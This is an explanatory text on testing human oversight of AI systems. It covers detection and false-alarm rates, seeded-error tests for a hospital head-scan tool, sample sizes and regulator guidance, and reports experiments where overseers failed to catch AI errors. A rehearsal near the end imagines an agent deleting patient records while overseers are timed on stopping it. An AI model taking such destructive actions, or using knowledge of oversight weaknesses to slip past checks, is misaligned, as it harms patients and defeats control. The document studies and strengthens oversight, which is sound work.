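The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Someone who rejects errors and correct outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

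Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| Ben | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 25 of 50 | 16 of 950 |
| Carl | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 |

Amira and Ben tell errors from correct outputs equally well, but Ben needs more evidence before he intervenes. If the organisation wants him to catch more errors, it could explain how much harm a missed error does, or stop making him file a report after every override. Training him to recognise errors wouldn't address his reluctance to intervene.

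Carl catches as many errors as Ben but is less able to tell errors from correct outputs, so he needs training, better information or a clearer display. If he only became more suspicious, he would have to reject about 33% of correct outputs to catch 80% of errors.

Whether Amira or Ben does the better job depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes. Amira catches 15 more errors than Ben but also wrongly rejects 79 more correct outputs. She is the better choice if a missed error is more than about five times as harmful as a wrong rejection. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* applies similar reasoning to an AI system that checks pills. A false alarm may briefly disrupt a pharmacist's work, while a miss can lead to a dispensing error, so the system should flag pills readily.

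The same calculation can show why a change to the display helped. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw the conventional approval prompt had a detection rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 8%, which is a d′ of about 1.3. With a single statement of what the action would do, the rates were 76% and 14%, a d′ of about 1.8. Reviewers were more willing to reject requests, but they were also better at telling bad requests from good ones. These figures are approximate because they combine many reviewers who may have had different standards.

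The formula assumes that the evidence for errors and for correct outputs follows two normal distributions with equal spread, which may not be true of real cases. It also gives no finite result if a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding a fraction of a case to the counts. For these reasons, it is best to report both rates alongside d′. The imaginary hospital's targets for unflagged scans, 90% detection and at most 0.5% false alarms, require a d′ of 3.9. A radiologist with Amira's ability could not meet both targets just by being more or less suspicious.

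### A test for the head-scan tool

The imaginary hospital can test its radiologists with seeded errors. The errors should come from old scans on which the tool missed a bleed. Removing the flag from an obvious bleed would be simpler, but radiologists would catch that error too easily. Two specialists should first agree on the right answer for each scan without seeing the tool's output or the original report.

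The test also needs false flags, correct flags and clear scans. If it included only missed bleeds, a radiologist could get a perfect score by reporting bleeding every time.

Regulators disagree about where to run such a test. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it as wrong and enter the right dose. AESIA wants providers to make this mode available only in test environments, because it could cause a real error in live use. The EDPS would allow anomalies to be planted regularly as long as they don't impair operators' performance or affect individuals.

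The hospital can use a copy of its reading system to test busy nights and compare arrangements without risk to patients. But radiologists know that nobody is waiting for those reports, so the hospital also needs a few seeded scans in its live queue. The safety officer would block each seeded report from reaching a ward and tell the radiologist about the test as soon as they signed it. The officer should also withdraw seeded scans when patients are waiting too long, although the hospital would then learn little from the live test about the busiest hours.

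The error rate and workload have to be realistic in both places. If half the scans contained an error, radiologists would look harder than they do at work, and if they had no phone calls or other interruptions, they would have more time for each scan. Radiologists should agree in advance to occasional tests but not know which scans are seeded. The people who score the reports should not know whether the radiologist had the tool.

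In the copy of the system, the hospital can compare three arrangements on the same set of scans:

- AI alone: the hospital takes the tool's stored outputs and counts its errors. Nobody has to read anything.
- People alone: radiologists read with the tool switched off.
- Both: radiologists read with the tool, under the normal rules for overriding it.

A computer randomly assigns scans so that each radiologist reads half with the AI tool and half without it, and no radiologist sees the same scan twice. Comparing the radiologists' results with the tool to the tool's results alone shows what the radiologists add. Comparing the radiologists' results with and without the tool shows whether it helps or misleads them.

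A test of radiologists who use AI should also include radiologists who work alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which people classified cases with help from a faulty AI system. Warning them about possible AI errors reduced the harm from its advice. But in one experiment, people who received AI help still made more errors than those who had none. Without the unaided group for comparison, the warning would have seemed to solve the problem.

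### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the hospital seeds 29 missed bleeds and its radiologists catch all of them. If their true detection rate were 90%, the chance of this would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. With 28 bleeds it would be 5.2%, slightly above the conventional 5% limit. The hospital therefore needs at least 29 seeded errors, all caught, to exclude a detection rate below 90% with 95% confidence.

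Waiting for natural errors takes much longer. If 1% of outputs are wrong, finding 29 errors takes about 2,900 cases, or 73 days for one radiologist at the limit of 40 scans a day. The imaginary hospital's tool misses about 42 bleeds in 9,600 scans, so 29 misses would take about 6,600 scans, or more than eight months. The hospital would also have to re-read all the unflagged scans to find them. If it seeds two missed bleeds a week into the live queue, it can finish in 15 weeks and knows the right answers from the start. Missed bleeds would then rise from about 0.4% to 1.5% of scans, still rare enough for a fair test of attention.

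If the radiologists miss even one seeded error, the hospital needs a larger sample. The table shows how many seeded errors it needs for each number of misses it allows. The last column gives the chance that radiologists who really catch 95% of errors will pass.

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Cases needed if 1% are wrong | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 2,900 | 23% |
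| 1 | 46 | 4,600 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 6,100 | 41% |
| 11 | 179 | 17,900 | 81% |

The test with 29 errors needs few cases, but radiologists who comfortably exceed the target would fail it more than three times in four. A failure is therefore a reason to test further and doesn't prove that they fall below 90%. The hospital has to choose the number of errors and allowed misses before it starts, because the 95% confidence would no longer hold if it kept adding cases until the result looked good.

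These numbers also hold only if each catch or miss is independent. If ten radiologists share 29 seeded bleeds, each sees about three, so the hospital learns about the department but almost nothing about any individual. If most of the bleeds are in the same part of the brain, the hospital learns less than it would from 29 independent cases.

Measuring false alarms requires a separate sample. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.5% with the same confidence, radiologists would have to read 598 clear scans without reporting a bleed in any of them. Ordinary work provides that many in less than a month, but a specialist would have to confirm that the scans are clear.

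### What routine records can show

An organisation can't run an experiment every week, so it will also rely on the records its overseers produce as they work. These records can show that something has changed, but they are poor evidence that oversight works.

An override rate is as hard to interpret as the 97% approval rate for coding agents, because it doesn't show which outputs were wrong. Amira and Ben have the same ability, but she overrides 13.5% of outputs and he overrides about 4%.

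A very low override rate is a reason to look more closely. In 2019, the law-firm blog Data Protection Report summarised the ICO's view that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. A high override rate may mean the system is bad. The EDPS checklist states that an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

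Review times are better evidence of neglect than of care. Nobody can read a head scan in two seconds, but a radiologist who keeps one open for ten minutes may be on the phone. Comparing review times for seeded errors and correct outputs is more informative. A radiologist who slows down on the errors has probably noticed something, and if they still accept the output, that suggests they are reluctant to intervene.

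Logs can show whether a reviewer opened the original document, the order in which they saw information and the reason they gave. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how very different decisions can leave similar records. In one recruitment process, a hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score. A log would record the same manager as making both decisions.

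The EDPS suggests sampling, for example, 10% of logs and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An employer that checks only the people it hired will never find the good candidates it rejected. A hospital that re-reads only the scans where a radiologist overrode the tool will learn how many overrides were right, but not how many of the tool's errors the radiologist accepted.

If two reviewers usually agree, that is weak evidence that oversight works, since both may be copying the AI. Their disagreements are more useful because they identify cases that a third person should examine and that might be worth seeding in a later test.

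### Tests that organisations have run

The European Commission has tested overseers directly in an experiment described by its EU Policy Lab (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI system and others from one designed to be fair.

The overseers followed about 55% of the recommendations whether or not the AI was fair. If we count rejecting the discriminatory system's advice as detection and rejecting the fair system's advice as a false alarm, both rates are about 45% and d′ is roughly zero. This is only a rough guide, because some of the discriminatory system's recommendations may have been fair. Still, the overseers showed no sign that they could tell the systems apart. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. The Commission's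 researchers concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

An earlier online experiment, by Biermann and colleagues in 2022, had a similar result. Walter reports that its participants could not identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations. The heart-sound trial is a partial exception because its participants caught 58% of errors even when the tool had failed completely.

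Anthropic is one company that has run a seeded-error test, in which testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Without knowing how often the testers also stopped safe commands (the false alarm rate), nobody can calculate their d′ or tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or were just used to clicking "approve".

Other regulators have published more advice than results. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends testing the review process on a sample of decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone gives reviewers misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful. AESIA developed its guide during Spain's pilot of a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out compliance with the AI Act, but the guide's examples are invented for teaching. Neither document gives a detection rate for real overseers.

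### When there is no agreed right answer

The Commission's researchers could test for discrimination only because they had decided what would count as discrimination. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that any test of whether overseers detect unfairness needs a standard for unfairness. Choosing one is difficult because a system often can't satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once.

An employer can begin with a narrow standard that few people would dispute. For the interview-scoring system described earlier, the standard might be that poor audio should not affect an applicant's chances. The employer could then take recorded interviews, add noise to a copy of each, and have the system score both versions. One group of hiring managers would see the clean version of an interview and another group the noisy one. If managers invite fewer applicants from the noisy versions, they have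 failed to correct the system's error.

Each manager sees only one version of an interview, so no individual manager can see the unfairness in this test. The test measures whether the whole arrangement, including any warning the system displays about audio quality, protects applicants. A process that passes could still be unfair in other ways. If people disagree about the standard, the employer can report results under several, but it still has to decide which to follow.

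### Rare disasters, recognised tests and updates

Some errors are so harmful that a 90% detection rate would be unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that overseers catch at least 99% of these errors, they would have to catch 299 seeded errors without a miss. For 99.9%, they would have to catch 2,995. Few organisations could run a test that large, and the seeded errors might not resemble the one that eventually causes a disaster. The test also can't show how often the AI will make such errors.

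Rehearsals are still worthwhile. The hospital could have an agent start to delete patient records in a copy of its database, then measure whether the overseer notices, how many records disappear before the agent stops, and whether employees can restore them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and a rehearsal shows whether someone presses the button in time. But one successful rehearsal is weak evidence that an overseer would stop a rare real incident. If the agent doesn't need to delete records, the hospital should remove its permission to do so rather than rely on an overseer to stop it.

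Overseers may also recognise a test. Seeded scans might have unusual patient numbers or lack earlier images, and radiologists talk to one another. Those who spot the test will look harder, so the measured detection rate will be too high. To check for this, the hospital can ask radiologists afterwards which scans they thought were seeded. If they guess much better than chance, the hospital should discard the result and disguise the next set more carefully. It can also compare the detection rate for seeded bleeds with the rate for natural misses that later came to light.

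Tests can change operators' behaviour even when the operators don't recognise them. The EDPS lists planted anomalies as a way to keep operators attentive, so good results may depend partly on continued testing. A hospital that tests for 15 weeks and then stops can't assume its radiologists will stay as alert.

Updates are a problem because a test result applies only to the system that overseers used in the test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that changing an agent's commands or feedback can alter its performance even if the underlying model is unchanged. The EDPS wants institutions to re-evaluate their oversight whenever a system changes, since new logic can make earlier training obsolete. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat an experiment. If a provider released an update every week, a full test each time would be impossible.

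The hospital can reduce the work by first running each new version on its stored scans, which takes no radiologist's time. If the tool makes the same errors at about the same rate and the display hasn't changed, the old result is probably still a fair guide until the next scheduled test. If the tool now misses small bleeds it used to find, the radiologists need a new test. They also need one if the tool gets much better, because rarer errors are easier to overlook. The new version may find all the bleeds in the seeded set, and then the hospital has to collect new misses before it can test anyone.
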